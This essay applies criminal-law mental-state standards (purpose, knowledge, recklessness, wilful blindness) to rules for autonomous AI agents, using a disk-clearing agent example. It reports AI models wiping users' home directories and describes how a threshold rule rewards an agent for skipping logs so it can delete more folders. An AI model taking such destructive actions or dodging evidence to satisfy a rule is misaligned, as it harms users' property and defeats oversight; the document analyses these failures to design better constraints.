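# Criminal Mental-State Standards as a Model for AI Constraints That Depend on What the System Believes

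## Moral constraints, degrees of belief and the four grades of criminal fault

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the mental element of a crime, meaning what a defendant must have intended, known or failed to notice before a court may convict. Someone who causes damage on purpose can go to prison, while someone who unknowingly causes the same damage can go free. Moral rules against harming people raise a similar question about the role of belief when the person following them is unsure what an act will do, as do the rules that developers give to AI systems that act on their own. Criminal lawyers have written down their answers in unusually exact terms, so criminal law is a natural place to look for a model.

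### Constraints and the risk of breaking them

A moral constraint is a rule against a kind of act, such as killing an innocent person or destroying someone else's property, that holds even when breaking it would do somewhat more good. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* gives a standard example in which killing one innocent person would supply organs to save five others, but is still wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines constraints by whose acts they concern. A constraint against lying gives a person a strong reason not to lie, but no equally strong reason to prevent other people's lies, so one should not lie even to stop several lies by others. Some philosophers, including Kant, have held that certain constraints are absolute. On milder views, a large enough good, perhaps saving a thousand lives, can override them.

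In examples like the organ case, everyone knows the facts by stipulation. Outside such examples, people are usually in some doubt, and not always about consequences. Someone under attack may not know whether the attacker is a murderer or an innocent person acting on a mistake. Someone who half remembers a promise cannot tell whether today's plans would break it.

A constraint that ruled out every act with some chance of breaching it would rule out nearly everything. Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights* recounts how Robert Nozick raised this problem for theories of rights in 1974: if people's rights against a risk of harm are as strong as their rights against the harm itself, the result is paralysis. Yet people frequently impose risks of serious harm on innocent others for trivial benefits, as Burri (2022) observes in *Conceptualising morally permissible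 risk imposition without quantified individual risks*. Lazar's example is driving to the shops for chocolate.

So a constraint needs some rule for handling risk. The simplest is a threshold: an act is permissible only if its probability of killing an innocent person is below, say, 0.1%. It is hard to explain why the line should be there and not at 0.2%, and thresholds also give odd results when risks add up. The encyclopedia illustrates the second problem with a case from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. Two skiers are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a sniper can stop them only by shooting them. The sniper may kill a deliberate murderer but not someone who is merely oblivious, and doesn't know which the skiers are. If the threshold is 10% and each skier has a 6% chance of being innocent, each shot is permissible on its own. But the chance that at least one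 of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6%, so shooting both is not permissible. If a defender of thresholds replies that each shot should be judged separately, then the sniper may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

The main alternative gives a breach a fixed weight and multiplies that weight by the probability of the breach. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, and saving any number of lives counts for at most 100. Then an act that is certain to kill an innocent person is never permissible, but an act with up to a 10% risk of doing so can be, if enough lives depend on it.

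Both approaches put a probability into the rule without specifying where it comes from. The sniper's 6% could be the sniper's actual confidence or the confidence that the sniper's evidence warrants, and the two may differ greatly if the sniper is careless.

### Actual credence, rational credence and track records

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. Here, *c* is the agent's actual credence that an act would break the constraint, and *r* is the rational credence, the one the agent's evidence supports. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, draws the same distinction and defines a credence as overconfident when it is more extreme, meaning closer to 0 or 1, than the rational credence. An agent can therefore be overconfident that an act is safe or that it is dangerous.

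Nobody can measure *r* directly, and some readers will doubt that there is such a number. Dorst's answer is that anyone who thinks people are sometimes more confident than they should be already accepts that there are facts about how confident they should be. (He treats the number as precise for simplicity; it could be a range.)

Psychologists can also measure how often a person's opinions turn out true. An agent is calibrated if 80% of the claims it is 80% confident in are true, and likewise at other levels of confidence. Otherwise it is miscalibrated. Dorst reports that about 200 people who answered questions on which of two cities is larger had an average confidence of 75% and got 45% right. Sometimes it is sound to conclude from such a result that people were irrational, but this takes an extra step, because a rational person can also be miscalibrated. In Dorst's example, an urn holds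 60 misprinted coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times. The rational credence in heads is 0.6 for each toss, but all ten tosses will land the same way, so a person with exactly the right credence every time will be miscalibrated.

Credences can also be well calibrated without being rational. Suppose a program clears out old folders, and one in ten matters to somebody. If the program assigns a credence of 0.10 to every folder mattering, without looking inside, it will be well calibrated over thousands of deletions. But it will also assign 0.10 to a folder titled "thesis, only copy". Calibration is a property of a long run of judgments, while *r* concerns one judgment and the evidence for it. A good record is often decent evidence that the individual judgments are rational, as Dorst accepts, but a constraint applies to one act at a time.

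### Three readings of a constraint

Another of Jackson's cases, which the encyclopedia uses, illustrates the choice. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which. Given all the facts, she ought to prescribe the cure. However, she cannot act on that advice, and we would blame her for gambling on B even if it cured him. Given her information, she ought to prescribe A. If a full cure scores 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, B and C each have an expected value of 0, against 90 for A.

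Jackson's Jill has considered the literature carefully, so her confidence matches her evidence. Suppose instead that she misreads a table and becomes 99% sure that B is the cure, although the literature still makes this only 50% likely. By her own credences, B has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 98, which is higher than A's 90. On her evidence, B's expected value is 0, so A is still the better choice.

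A constraint can take its cue from any of these standpoints:

- On the **fact-relative reading**, it applies according to what the act in fact does.
- On the **rational-credence reading**, which philosophers also call evidence-relative, it applies according to *r*.
- On the **actual-credence reading**, also called belief-relative, it applies according to *c*.

With a threshold *t*, the rational-credence reading forbids acting when *r* is at least *t*, and the actual-credence reading forbids acting when *c* is at least *t*.

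There is a case for tying moral constraints to the facts, to the agent's beliefs or to the agent's evidence. Lazar thinks that someone who kills by accident, with no way of knowing, has still breached a duty to the victim, although the killer may be fully excused. He stays neutral on whether beliefs or evidence determine what an agent may do given imperfect information. But he takes the doctor's maxim "first do no harm" to apply "in light of the information you ought to have", which favours evidence and may go further, since that information could include a journal article the doctor never opened.

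The forum post *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* defends the actual-credence reading. It arose from a dispute among people worried about AI over whether supporting an AI company breaches a constraint. The post argues that it does only if the supporter believes the company is likely to cause great harm, and that a critic who thinks the supporter's beliefs are mistaken should dispute those beliefs instead of alleging a breach. One commenter objected that a shared rule exists to coordinate people who disagree, so its scope should not depend on each person's opinions. The objection has some force, since on the actual-credence reading a person can escape a constraint by holding a false belief. But a rule that applies because of facts people do not believe gives them little guidance.

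Some philosophers decline to choose because they think "ought" has several legitimate senses, but a criminal court has to choose because it must convict or acquit.

### The four grades

Most American lawyers learn the framework in section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a model statute from 1962 that legislatures could adopt or adapt. Older statutes relied on words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning (H2O, *MPC culpability definitions*), and the drafters wanted legislatures to replace them with four defined terms. *The Psychology and the Mens Rea* (Creim and Burrow, 2025) reports that most states now use the Code's hierarchy. Federal statutes still have no uniform definitions, though federal courts sometimes turn to the Code for guidance (Congressional Research Service, *Mental States in Criminal Law*, 2026).

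| Grade | What it requires | Own mind or reasonable person? | Credence it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The conduct or the harm is the person's "conscious object" | Own mind | Neither directly: it is an aim, and can go with a low *c* |
| Knowledge | Awareness of the relevant fact, or that a result is "practically certain" | Own mind | *c* close to 1 |
| Recklessness | The person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" | Own mind for awareness of the risk; a law-abiding person's conduct for whether taking it was a gross deviation | *c* high enough to make the risk substantial, though short of certainty |
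| Negligence | The person "should be aware" of such a risk, and failing to perceive it is a gross deviation from reasonable care | Reasonable person | *r* high enough to make the risk substantial, while *c* is low |

The last column is a translation of the Code, which contains no probabilities. What a reasonable person would notice is only a rough proxy for what an agent's evidence supports, but it is not an arbitrary one, because the negligence test takes account of "the circumstances known to him" and so starts from the defendant's own information.

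The Congressional Research Service illustrates the four grades with a glass on a crowded rooftop. A baseball fan who throws the glass at a rival supporter below, hoping to hit him, acts purposely. A patron who drops it on the crowd, not caring whether it hits anyone but almost sure that it will, acts knowingly. The other two patrons each set a glass on the ledge, where somebody bumps it and it falls on a person below. The patron who realised this might happen is reckless, and the one who didn't, though a reasonable person would have, is negligent.

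The US Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* lists the four grades, from most to least culpable, as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. According to the American Law Institute (2021), Justice Elena Kagan's reason for this order was that purposeful and knowing people choose the harm with full awareness, whereas reckless and negligent people show too little concern about a risk of injury. The defendant's mental state does not matter for a limited class of crimes called strict liability offences, which are the closest criminal law comes to the fact-relative reading.

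Courts attach a grade of fault to each element of an offence, not to the act as a whole. The Code requires fault "with respect to each material element", which may be the conduct itself, a surrounding circumstance or a result. In a problem from H2O's *Mens Rea*, a chapter of an open casebook, Sam has agreed to feed a friend's dog, forgets the address and walks into a stranger's house. One of the Connecticut trespass statutes in the same chapter covers a person who enters a building "knowing that such person is not licensed or privileged to do so". Sam entered on purpose, but he lacks the fault this statute requires because he did not know that he had no permission, the circumstance that would make his entry a trespass. Legislatures can also require different grades for different elements of one offence. Connecticut's first-degree burglary statute covers someone who unlawfully enters a building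 and injures a person in the process, and it requires intent to commit a crime there but only recklessness about the injury.

Under section 2.02(5), the grades rise from negligence through recklessness and knowledge to purpose, and proof of a higher grade satisfies a requirement for any lower one. Proving that he meant to kill is therefore no defence for a defendant charged with causing a death negligently. The ordering does not depend on credence alone, because a person can act purposely even when his credence is low. Someone who fires at a distant enemy, expecting to miss and hoping to hit, may have a *c* of only 0.05. He still acts purposely as to the death, and so meets a requirement of knowledge that his credence alone would fall far short of satisfying.

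### An automated agent short of disk space

Lazar gives artificial agents as one reason to work out how moral constraints apply under risk. Engineers already build these agents on probability and decision theory, and he warns that without a worked-out alternative, the agents will all be consequentialists, judging acts only by their outcomes.

Suppose an operator tells an automated agent to free storage space on a shared server. The agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions with little or no human direction at each step. It finds a large folder that nobody has opened for two years and considers deleting it. The folder may hold the only copy of a stranger's work, in which case deleting it would break the constraint against destroying other people's property.

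AI systems have made mistakes of this kind. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had wiped users' home directories, which hold their personal files, while trying to overwrite a setting for a temporary directory. OpenAI called it "an honest mistake". Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* covers a case in which Anthropic's model mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

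The storage example has three versions, which differ in what the agent has seen and what it makes of it.

| Version | *c* | *r* | The agent's evidence and what it makes of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.02 | 0.40 | The files carry a stranger's name and the logs show no backup, but the agent takes them for leftover temporary data |
| Underconfident | 0.30 | 0.01 | The logs show that the operator's own software generates the folder and can rebuild it, but the agent still suspects that it holds somebody's work |
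| Well-calibrated | 0.40 | 0.40 | The same evidence as in the overconfident version, which the agent weighs correctly |

Each number is the probability that deletion would break the constraint, so it combines the probabilities of several elements. An *r* of 0.40 might come from a 0.8 probability that the folder belongs to a stranger, multiplied by a 0.5 probability that, if it does, no other copy exists.

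The first two labels follow Dorst's usage. A credence of 0.02 is more extreme than 0.40, so the first agent is too sure that the folder is safe. A credence of 0.30 is less extreme than 0.01, so the second agent is not sure enough. Strictly, "well-calibrated" describes a record rather than a single judgment, so we assume that each agent's judgment here is typical of it. About 40% of the folders to which the overconfident agent gives 0.02 turn out to be somebody's only copy, as do about 40% of those to which the well-calibrated agent gives 0.40. The example does not specify whether this particular folder is an only copy.

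## Purpose and knowledge: aiming at a harm and being nearly certain of it

All three storage agents are trying to free disk space, not to destroy anybody's work, but they differ in how likely they think it is that somebody will lose something. These estimates matter a great deal to whether an agent acts knowingly, but hardly at all to whether it acts purposely.

### Purpose at long odds

Suppose the gunman firing at a distant enemy thinks he has only a 1% chance of hitting. If he hits, he still kills purposely, because section 2.02 sets no minimum probability for purpose. Suppose a delivery driver cuts across a crowded square, also thinking there is a 1% chance he will kill somebody. He has the same *c* as the gunman and may well be reckless, but he has no purpose to kill.

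A constraint based only on credence would have to treat these two alike. A 2% threshold would let both go ahead. Lowering it to 0.5% would stop the gunman, but also everyone else who runs a 1% risk, whatever their reason. So a constraint modelled on criminal law needs a separate clause for purpose that applies at any credence.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion from moral philosophy. He argues that constraints apply primarily to intentional acts, and that a risk changes what kind of act someone performs. In his example, a farmer could save days by driving a truck across fields where children often play, too small to see from the cab. He may not do this to get his wheat to market. But he seems to be required to do it if the truck is carrying food to a famine and it is harvest time, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children out. Tenenbaum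 accepts that probability matters in such cases, but denies that the verdict has to come from multiplying a value by a probability, as it does in the weighting approach. On his view, the same 1% calls for different verdicts because the gunman and the driver are doing different things.

Purpose works differently for circumstances, where the Code requires only that the person is aware of the circumstance, or "believes or hopes" that it exists. In *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (2022, first published in 2003), Simons thinks "hopes" goes too far. Read literally, it covers a man who buys a watch hoping that it is stolen, although he is confident that it isn't and would have bought it either way. Simons found no reported case that relied on hope alone, and doubts that a bare wish justifies punishment.

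A constraint might avoid probabilities altogether by forbidding only purposeful harm. The doctrine of double effect, a long-standing ethical principle, treats harm a person intends, as an end or a means, more strictly than harm the person merely foresees. Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, says this distinction is almost the same as the one between purpose and knowledge. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers whether someone who believes in absolute constraints could use the doctrine to avoid dealing with probabilities. A bomber pilot may not know whether he will kill civilians, but perhaps he can be certain that he doesn't intend to.

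Huemer gives two reasons why this does not solve the problem. First, people may have unconscious intentions, so they may be wrong even about their own aims, though the constraint could cover only conscious intentions. Second, and more seriously, a person can intend to harm someone who may or may not be innocent. The sniper on the ski slope intends to kill the skier but is unsure whether the skier is innocent, which is the circumstance that would make the killing wrong. Knowing his own aims does not resolve that doubt. The Code's definition would not help either, because the sniper neither believes nor hopes that the skier is innocent. So when harm is the purpose, the probability of success does not matter, but the constraint still needs a rule for the probability that the target is a forbidden one.

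### How near to certain is near enough?

The Code defines knowledge of a result as awareness that it is practically certain, since nobody can have more than a very high probability to go on when predicting the future. It defines knowledge of an existing fact, such as that the goods in the van are stolen, simply as awareness of that fact.

Both can be read as thresholds on actual credence. An agent acts knowingly when *c* is at or above some *k* near 1 and, as Simons points out, what it believes is also true. But an agent deciding what to do has no access to the truth apart from its beliefs and evidence, so the rule it can use is not to act when *c* ≥ *k*.

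The Code gives no value for *k*. Simons asks whether practical certainty means close to 100%, or whether 80% would do, and recommends a clearer standard even if lawmakers are uncomfortable with a number. Some states use different wording. Texas uses "reasonably certain", while Ohio requires only awareness that a result will "probably" follow, which Simons takes to mean more likely than not. The examples below use a *k* of 0.95, but the law provides no basis for choosing it over 0.90 or 0.99.

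Whatever value *k* has, it does not depend on the agent's reasons for acting. Someone who is practically certain of causing a death knows they will cause it, whether their reason is trivial or noble, and any justification has to be considered separately.

Neither definition uses the rational credence *r*. Under the Code, someone who is sure on terrible evidence that an act will kill, and turns out to be right, has killed knowingly, but someone who stubbornly fails to draw that conclusion from overwhelming evidence has not. Jurors cannot directly observe what a defendant believed, so Connecticut's model instructions, which H2O reprints, let them infer knowledge from what a reasonable person of honest intention would have concluded in the defendant's situation. A high *r* is then evidence of a high *c*. Washington's statute goes further and treats having information that would lead a reasonable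 person to the belief as a form of knowledge. Simons notes that this makes a type of negligence sufficient for "knowledge".

### Section 2.02(7), step by step

Awareness that a fact exists is a demanding test if it means being sure. Smugglers rarely look inside the suitcase. The Code therefore adds subsection (7), which relaxes the requirement for facts and leaves the practical-certainty test for results alone. It works like this:

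1. The offence must require knowledge that a particular fact exists, such as that a package contains drugs.
2. The requirement is met if the person is "aware of a high probability" of that fact.
3. It is not met, however, if he "actually believes that it does not exist".

In a case from Simons, a man gives a courier a locked box and its key, and offers her $200 to take it to a friend in another city. She knows he deals marijuana, and she doesn't open the box. If she thinks it 90% likely that the box contains marijuana, she knows it does under subsection (7), because she is aware of a high probability and doesn't believe otherwise. She would not count as knowing if *k* were 0.95.

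Simons finds only a hint of how high a "high probability" must be. The Code's official commentaries describe Ohio's "probable" as broader than the Code's own test, which suggests a figure well above 50%. But then step 3 looks incoherent. If belief is purely a matter of credence, a courier who thinks the box more likely than not contains drugs cannot also believe that it doesn't, so the exception never applies.

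The exception can make sense if its two halves refer to different credences. Suppose a mother finds scales and a roll of cash in her son's room. She realises that most people who keep such things are selling drugs, but she sincerely believes that her son is not. She recognises that *r* is high, while her own *c* stays low. Step 3 then excuses her, because what she actually believes takes priority over what she can see the evidence supports. Justice Anthony Kennedy relied on a similar possibility in a 2011 dissent, when he wrote that a person can believe there is a "high probability" of infringing a patent and still conclude that there is no infringement.

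If this reading is right, subsection (7) firmly bases knowledge on actual credence. This is awkward for a constraint on automated agents. An agent could list the evidence that a folder belongs to a stranger, report that such evidence is usually right, and delete the folder anyway without counting as knowing that it was a stranger's, as long as it had somehow sincerely concluded that this case was different.

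### Agents that avoid the evidence

In subsection (7), the drafters tried to capture an older doctrine called wilful blindness, under which people who deliberately avoid learning something can be treated as if they knew it. But the subsection doesn't mention deliberate avoidance. Simons thinks this omission defeats the purpose of the doctrine, which is to treat people as harshly as knowing offenders when their reason for not knowing is itself culpable.

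The Supreme Court set out the missing part in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil case about deep fryers in which the Court borrowed its test from criminal law. According to FindLaw, a legal website, the French company SEB held a US patent on a fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired an attorney to check whether its design infringed any patents, without telling him it had copied SEB's. He did not find SEB's patent and wrote a reassuring letter, and Pentalpha began supplying fryers for sale in the United States.

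A company is liable for inducing others to infringe a patent only if it knows that their actions are infringement. The lower court had held that deliberately disregarding a known risk that a patent existed was a form of actual knowledge. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it would treat recklessness as knowledge. For deliberate ignorance to count as knowledge, Justice Samuel Alito wrote, the defendant must subjectively believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". He reasoned that such a person "can almost be said to have actually known" it.

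Pentalpha lost even under this stricter test. Its chief executive was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack US patent markings. The Court could think of no motive for withholding information from the attorney except to be able to claim ignorance later.

Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and that judges should not widen a statute because they think two states of mind are equally bad. He was not sure, for example, that a lawyer who avoids finding out that his client is lying on the stand is as culpable as one who knowingly puts on false testimony. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary, since the jury might have inferred actual knowledge from the same facts. His point about statutes has less force for a constraint that somebody is free to write from scratch, but his point about lawyers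 still matters, because some reasons for not looking may be better than others.

In a new version of the server example, the agent's credence is 0.70 that deleting a folder would destroy somebody's only copy. The agent could find out for certain by reading one log, but it doesn't. The table is based on the assumption that 0.70 counts as a high probability, which is arguable.

| Rule | The agent just doesn't open the log | The agent sets its search to skip the log |
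|---|---|---|
| Never act when *c* ≥ 0.95 | Permits deletion | Permits deletion |
| Section 2.02(7) | Forbids deletion | Forbids deletion |
| Wilful blindness as in *Global-Tech* | Unclear | Forbids deletion |
| Never act when *r* ≥ 0.95, on the evidence the agent has | Permits deletion | Permits deletion |

The opinion itself leaves this unclear. The Court faulted the lower court's test for not requiring "active efforts" to avoid knowledge, but its most telling evidence was Pentalpha's failure to mention that it had copied the fryer. Simons also describes a courier who leaves the box locked as a standard case of the doctrine.

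Perhaps more surprisingly, the last row shows that a rational-credence reading does not solve the problem of wilful ignorance on its own. An agent that avoids evidence keeps *r* low as well as *c*, because *r* is the credence that its present evidence supports. To cover this agent, the constraint would have to refer to the evidence the agent ought to have gathered, as Lazar's version of the doctor's maxim does.

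A plain threshold also rewards the agent for avoiding evidence. With a credence of 0.70, the agent should expect that reading the log will move its credence to about 1 seven times in ten and to about 0 the other three. It can therefore delete three folders in ten if it reads the logs, but all ten if it doesn't, since 0.70 is below 0.95. Developers who trained an agent under this rule and rewarded it for freeing space would be rewarding it for not reading logs. Subsection (7) removes that incentive for any credence that qualifies as high, because an agent at 0.70 may not delete until it has checked. But neither subsection (7) nor *Global-Tech* covers an agent with a credence of 0.40, so it can avoid evidence without limit.

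### Not caring

Wilful blindness is one of several fixes to the four grades, and Simons thinks the need for these fixes reveals a fault in the whole design. Apart from purpose, the grades rank people by what they believe, or should have believed, rather than by what they want and care about. He offers two manufacturers as a counterexample. One carefully studies the safety of a design and wrongly judges that its benefits slightly outweigh its risks. The other is in a hurry to sell and doesn't bother to study the risks. The careful company knows far more about the danger, so the grades rank it as worse, but the careless one seems more to blame.

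In another of his cases, a man tortures a victim for pleasure. He knows this endangers the victim's life but plans to keep him alive so the torture can continue. The victim dies. The torturer had no purpose to kill, and death was not practically certain, so under the simple hierarchy he is guilty of reckless manslaughter rather than murder. American law avoids this result with a category called "depraved heart" or "extreme indifference" murder, for reckless killers who seem as culpable as knowing ones. German and Dutch law have a somewhat similar category for people who "accept" the risk of a harmful side effect, though the test is notoriously vague. Simons takes jurors' trouble in telling knowledge from recklessness as a further sign that people care about more than how probable the harm was.

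This is a good objection to the grades as a ranking of blame, but a weaker one to their use as a model for constraints, because Simons is mostly asking how culpable someone is for conduct that is already unjustifiable. The torturer doesn't need a rule about credence to know he should stop. The careless manufacturer is still a problem for the model. It has a low credence in harm because it didn't care enough to check, whereas Pentalpha was avoiding finding out. *Global-Tech* does not cover this case, because the manufacturer neither believed that harm was highly probable nor took steps to avoid learning of it. Whether an AI system can be indifferent is a hard question, but developers can at least observe whether it checks when checking takes little effort and someone else would bear the loss.

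### One act or a hundred thousand

So far, each agent has faced one decision. A person who repeats a slightly risky act many times can be nearly certain that at least one repetition will cause harm, without being nearly certain that any particular one will.

Suppose an agent performs 100,000 acts, each with an independent 0.0001 risk of harming someone. The chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.9999^100000, which is more than 0.9999, and the expected number of harms is 10. With a *k* of 0.95, the agent "knows" that it will harm someone once it plans about 30,000 acts. Its credence that any given act will do harm is still 0.0001, so it does not know of any particular act that it will harm someone.

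Simons holds that knowledge about the whole activity should usually not count. A man who drives 700,000 miles over a lifetime can predict at least one faultless accident that damages somebody's car, but he is not guilty of knowingly destroying property. Walmart is so large that it knows to a statistical certainty that thousands of its workers are undocumented, however carefully it screens them, but Simons does not think it knowingly hires undocumented workers. He makes limited exceptions, such as for knowingly imposing a high, concentrated risk of serious harm on another person. If all 100,000 of the acts above endangered the same person, that person would almost certainly be harmed, and it would be hard to call the knowledge merely statistical.

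Counting knowledge about whole activities seems to forbid too much. Huemer's example is the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. Any court that convicts on less than certainty will eventually convict innocent people, and everyone who sets up courts knows this. If setting up a court therefore counts as knowingly punishing the innocent, Anscombe's constraint rules out criminal justice.

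Refusing to count it also creates a problem. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) illustrates this with two skiers, where each shot is below the threshold but the pair is above it. A knowledge threshold has the same problem, though it is set much higher. If *k* is 0.95, an agent may perform an act that it is 90% sure will kill an innocent person. Given two such acts with independent risks, the chance that at least one kills is 1 − 0.1², or 99%, so the agent may do either but not both. Huemer points out that this violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which says that if it is fine to do A whether or not one does B, and fine to do B whether or not one does A, it should be fine to do both.

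No clever choice of threshold will help. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that a rule which judges an act by its own risk against a fixed limit, without looking at the alternatives, cannot meet four conditions together:

- It gives a verdict on every act.
- It permits some risky acts.
- It forbids some acts that are not certain to breach the constraint.
- It treats morally equivalent acts alike, which includes treating a series of acts in the same way as a single act with the same overall risk.

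A defender of such a rule has to drop a condition, argue that a series of acts is never really equivalent to a single act, or name one level of description as correct.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, takes the last route and judges each choice separately. The number of choices depends on how many outcomes the agent controls independently, not on how many actions it takes. A sniper who could hit both skiers with one bullet, but could also shoot either of them alone, is making two choices and may take the double shot. If he can only shoot both or neither, he is making a single choice whose risk is over the limit, so he may not shoot. Tarsney concedes that this difference is extremely counterintuitive, but the approach gives the verdict on driving that Simons wants, since a driver decides on each trip separately.

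### One system, many copies

A developer can start 100,000 copies of an AI system with about as much effort as one. Suppose each copy performs one act that has a 0.0001 risk of harming someone. A rule against knowingly harming anyone would permit every copy to act, and if they all did, about ten people would be harmed without any copy breaking the rule.

Tarsney's test points to the developer as the one who faces a single choice here. A copy controls only its own act. The developer typically cannot approve or block each act as it comes up, and decides only whether to release the system and with what safeguards, like the sniper whose only shot is the double one. The developer's relevant credence is therefore the one about the whole deployment, which is above 0.9999.

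It would be tempting to conclude that developers should follow the "never knowingly" rule at the level of the deployment, but this has the fault that Huemer found in Anscombe's constraint. Nearly any product that enough people use will hurt someone, and its makers know it. There is also a less obvious fault. The figure of 0.9999 depends on independent risks, and copies of one system are not independent in the way that 100,000 human drivers are. They share the same trained parameters, so they may share the same blind spot. In the extreme case, either every copy does harm or none does:

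| | Chance of at least one harm | Expected harms | Worst plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | More than 0.9999 | 10 | About 20 or 25 harms |
| One shared error | 0.0001 | 10 | 100,000 harms |

A "never knowingly" rule applied to the whole deployment would forbid the system with independent errors and permit the one with the shared error. That seems backwards, because a developer can notice ten scattered harms and fix the system. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 simultaneous harms produces the same average number of harms, but if they happened, they would be much harder to recover from. Real systems will be somewhere between these two extremes.

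So knowledge is the wrong test for a deployment. The developer needs some other limit, perhaps on the expected number of harms and on how many could happen at once, and must weigh these against the system's benefits. Whether a risk is worth taking first becomes part of the Code's test at recklessness.

### Never knowingly destroy other people's property

In the original storage example, deleting the folder is practically certain to erase the files. The only doubt is about the circumstances, namely whose files they are and whether there is another copy. Subsection (7) is therefore the relevant test, and its threshold of "high probability" is lower than practical certainty. Even so, the rule "never knowingly destroy other people's property" permits all three agents to delete the folder, because none of their credences (0.02, 0.30 and 0.40) can plausibly be called a high probability.

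The Code would have a court consider each element separately, and this can change the verdict. Suppose the well-calibrated agent's 0.40 is the product of a 0.8 credence that the folder belongs to a stranger and a 0.5 credence that no other copy exists. The first may well count as knowledge, but the second does not. If the second were also 0.8, the agent would arguably know each element, although its credence that deletion would break the constraint would be only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether *k* applies to each element separately or to all of them together.

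Purpose would matter more. If an operator told an agent to destroy a rival's work, and the agent adopted that aim and deleted the folder as its best guess at where the work was, it would act purposely even at a credence of 0.02 that the work was there. Since purpose satisfies a requirement of knowledge, the "never knowingly" rule would forbid the deletion.

The rule is very weak for agents that are just clearing space. If either the overconfident or the well-calibrated agent deletes a thousand folders like this one, about 400 people lose their work, and none of the deletions counts as a knowing breach.

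Lowering *k* would not fully fix this. The rule would stop the well-calibrated agent only if *k* were 0.40 or less, which is not knowledge in any ordinary sense. If *k* were 0.30, the rule would also stop the underconfident agent, whose folder is almost certainly harmless to delete, and would still let the overconfident agent, at 0.02, go ahead.

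## Recklessness: taking a risk one is aware of

A rule against knowingly destroying another person's work does not cover someone who thinks an act might well destroy it but is not nearly certain. Criminal law covers such people under recklessness. Recklessness is also the default grade of fault in the American Law Institute's Code. Where a statute specifies no grade for an element of an offence, section 2.02(3) requires at least recklessness. Many states that borrowed from the Code left the default out. In a count that Simons cites, eleven states kept recklessness as the default, six chose negligence and one chose knowledge.

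### Whose view counts for each part

The Code's definition has four parts, which divide between the actor's own mind and an outside standard.

| Part | Whose view counts |
|---|---|
| The person is conscious of a risk | The actor's |
| The risk is substantial | The actor must see it as substantial; scholars disagree about whether it must also be substantial in fact |
| The risk is unjustifiable | An outside standard |
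| Disregarding the risk is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act | An outside standard, applied to "the circumstances known to him" |

The Code's text doesn't make clear whether a reckless person must also realise that the risk is unjustifiable. Simons concludes from the official commentaries that this isn't necessary. In his example, a speeding driver sees a pedestrian and tells his passenger that he can probably avoid the pedestrian, but that the risk is worth taking anyway. The remark shows that the driver is aware of a substantial risk, and his opinion that it's worth taking is no defence. Joshua Dressler, another criminal law scholar, would require people to be aware that the risk is very likely unjustifiable. But a driver could then escape conviction by caring very little about pedestrians.

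A constraint modelled on recklessness would therefore depend on an agent's own estimate of the risk but not on its priorities. An agent that valued free disk space above everything else could not justify deleting a stranger's files on that basis.

It is less clear what a person must be aware of. Suppose a driver runs a red light, knowing that this is dangerous but not noticing a nearby pedestrian. If recklessness requires awareness of that pedestrian, many dangerous drivers aren't reckless. If it only requires knowing that a type of conduct is risky, almost anyone distracted by a phone while driving is reckless, because almost everyone knows that phones distract drivers. Simons describes a Colorado case in which a drunk driver hit a car carrying children. The driver didn't know they were there, but the court found enough evidence of reckless child abuse because he had disregarded the risk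 that any car on the road might have children in it. English law has changed more than once on whether recklessness requires noticing the risk at all.

For the storage agents, *c* still means an agent's credence about the particular folder, not a general awareness that clearing out old folders sometimes destroys people's work.

### A threshold that moves

The rule forbids acting when *c* ≥ *t*. It has the same form as the rule for knowledge, but the knowledge threshold *k* was fixed, whereas *t* depends on what is at stake. *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* (Johnson, 2011) quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that the probability needed to make conduct unjustifiable must vary with the size of the harm and the usefulness of the conduct.

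Let *B* be the good that acting would do and *L* the badness of breaking the constraint. The expected harm is *c* × *L*, which outweighs the good when *c* is greater than *B*/*L*. We can therefore set the threshold *t* = *B*/*L*, which rises with the good that acting would do and falls with the gravity of the harm. For a constraint, *L* has to be larger than the victim's loss alone, or the rule would be ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

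If a routine clear-out has a benefit of 1 and destroying someone's only copy has a harm of 10, then *t* is 0.10. If a full disk were about to crash the server, *B* might be 5 and *t* would be 0.50. Criminal law also requires a gross deviation, which would raise the threshold for conviction further so that courts don't punish close calls. A rule about what to do needs that margin less, and the examples here omit it.

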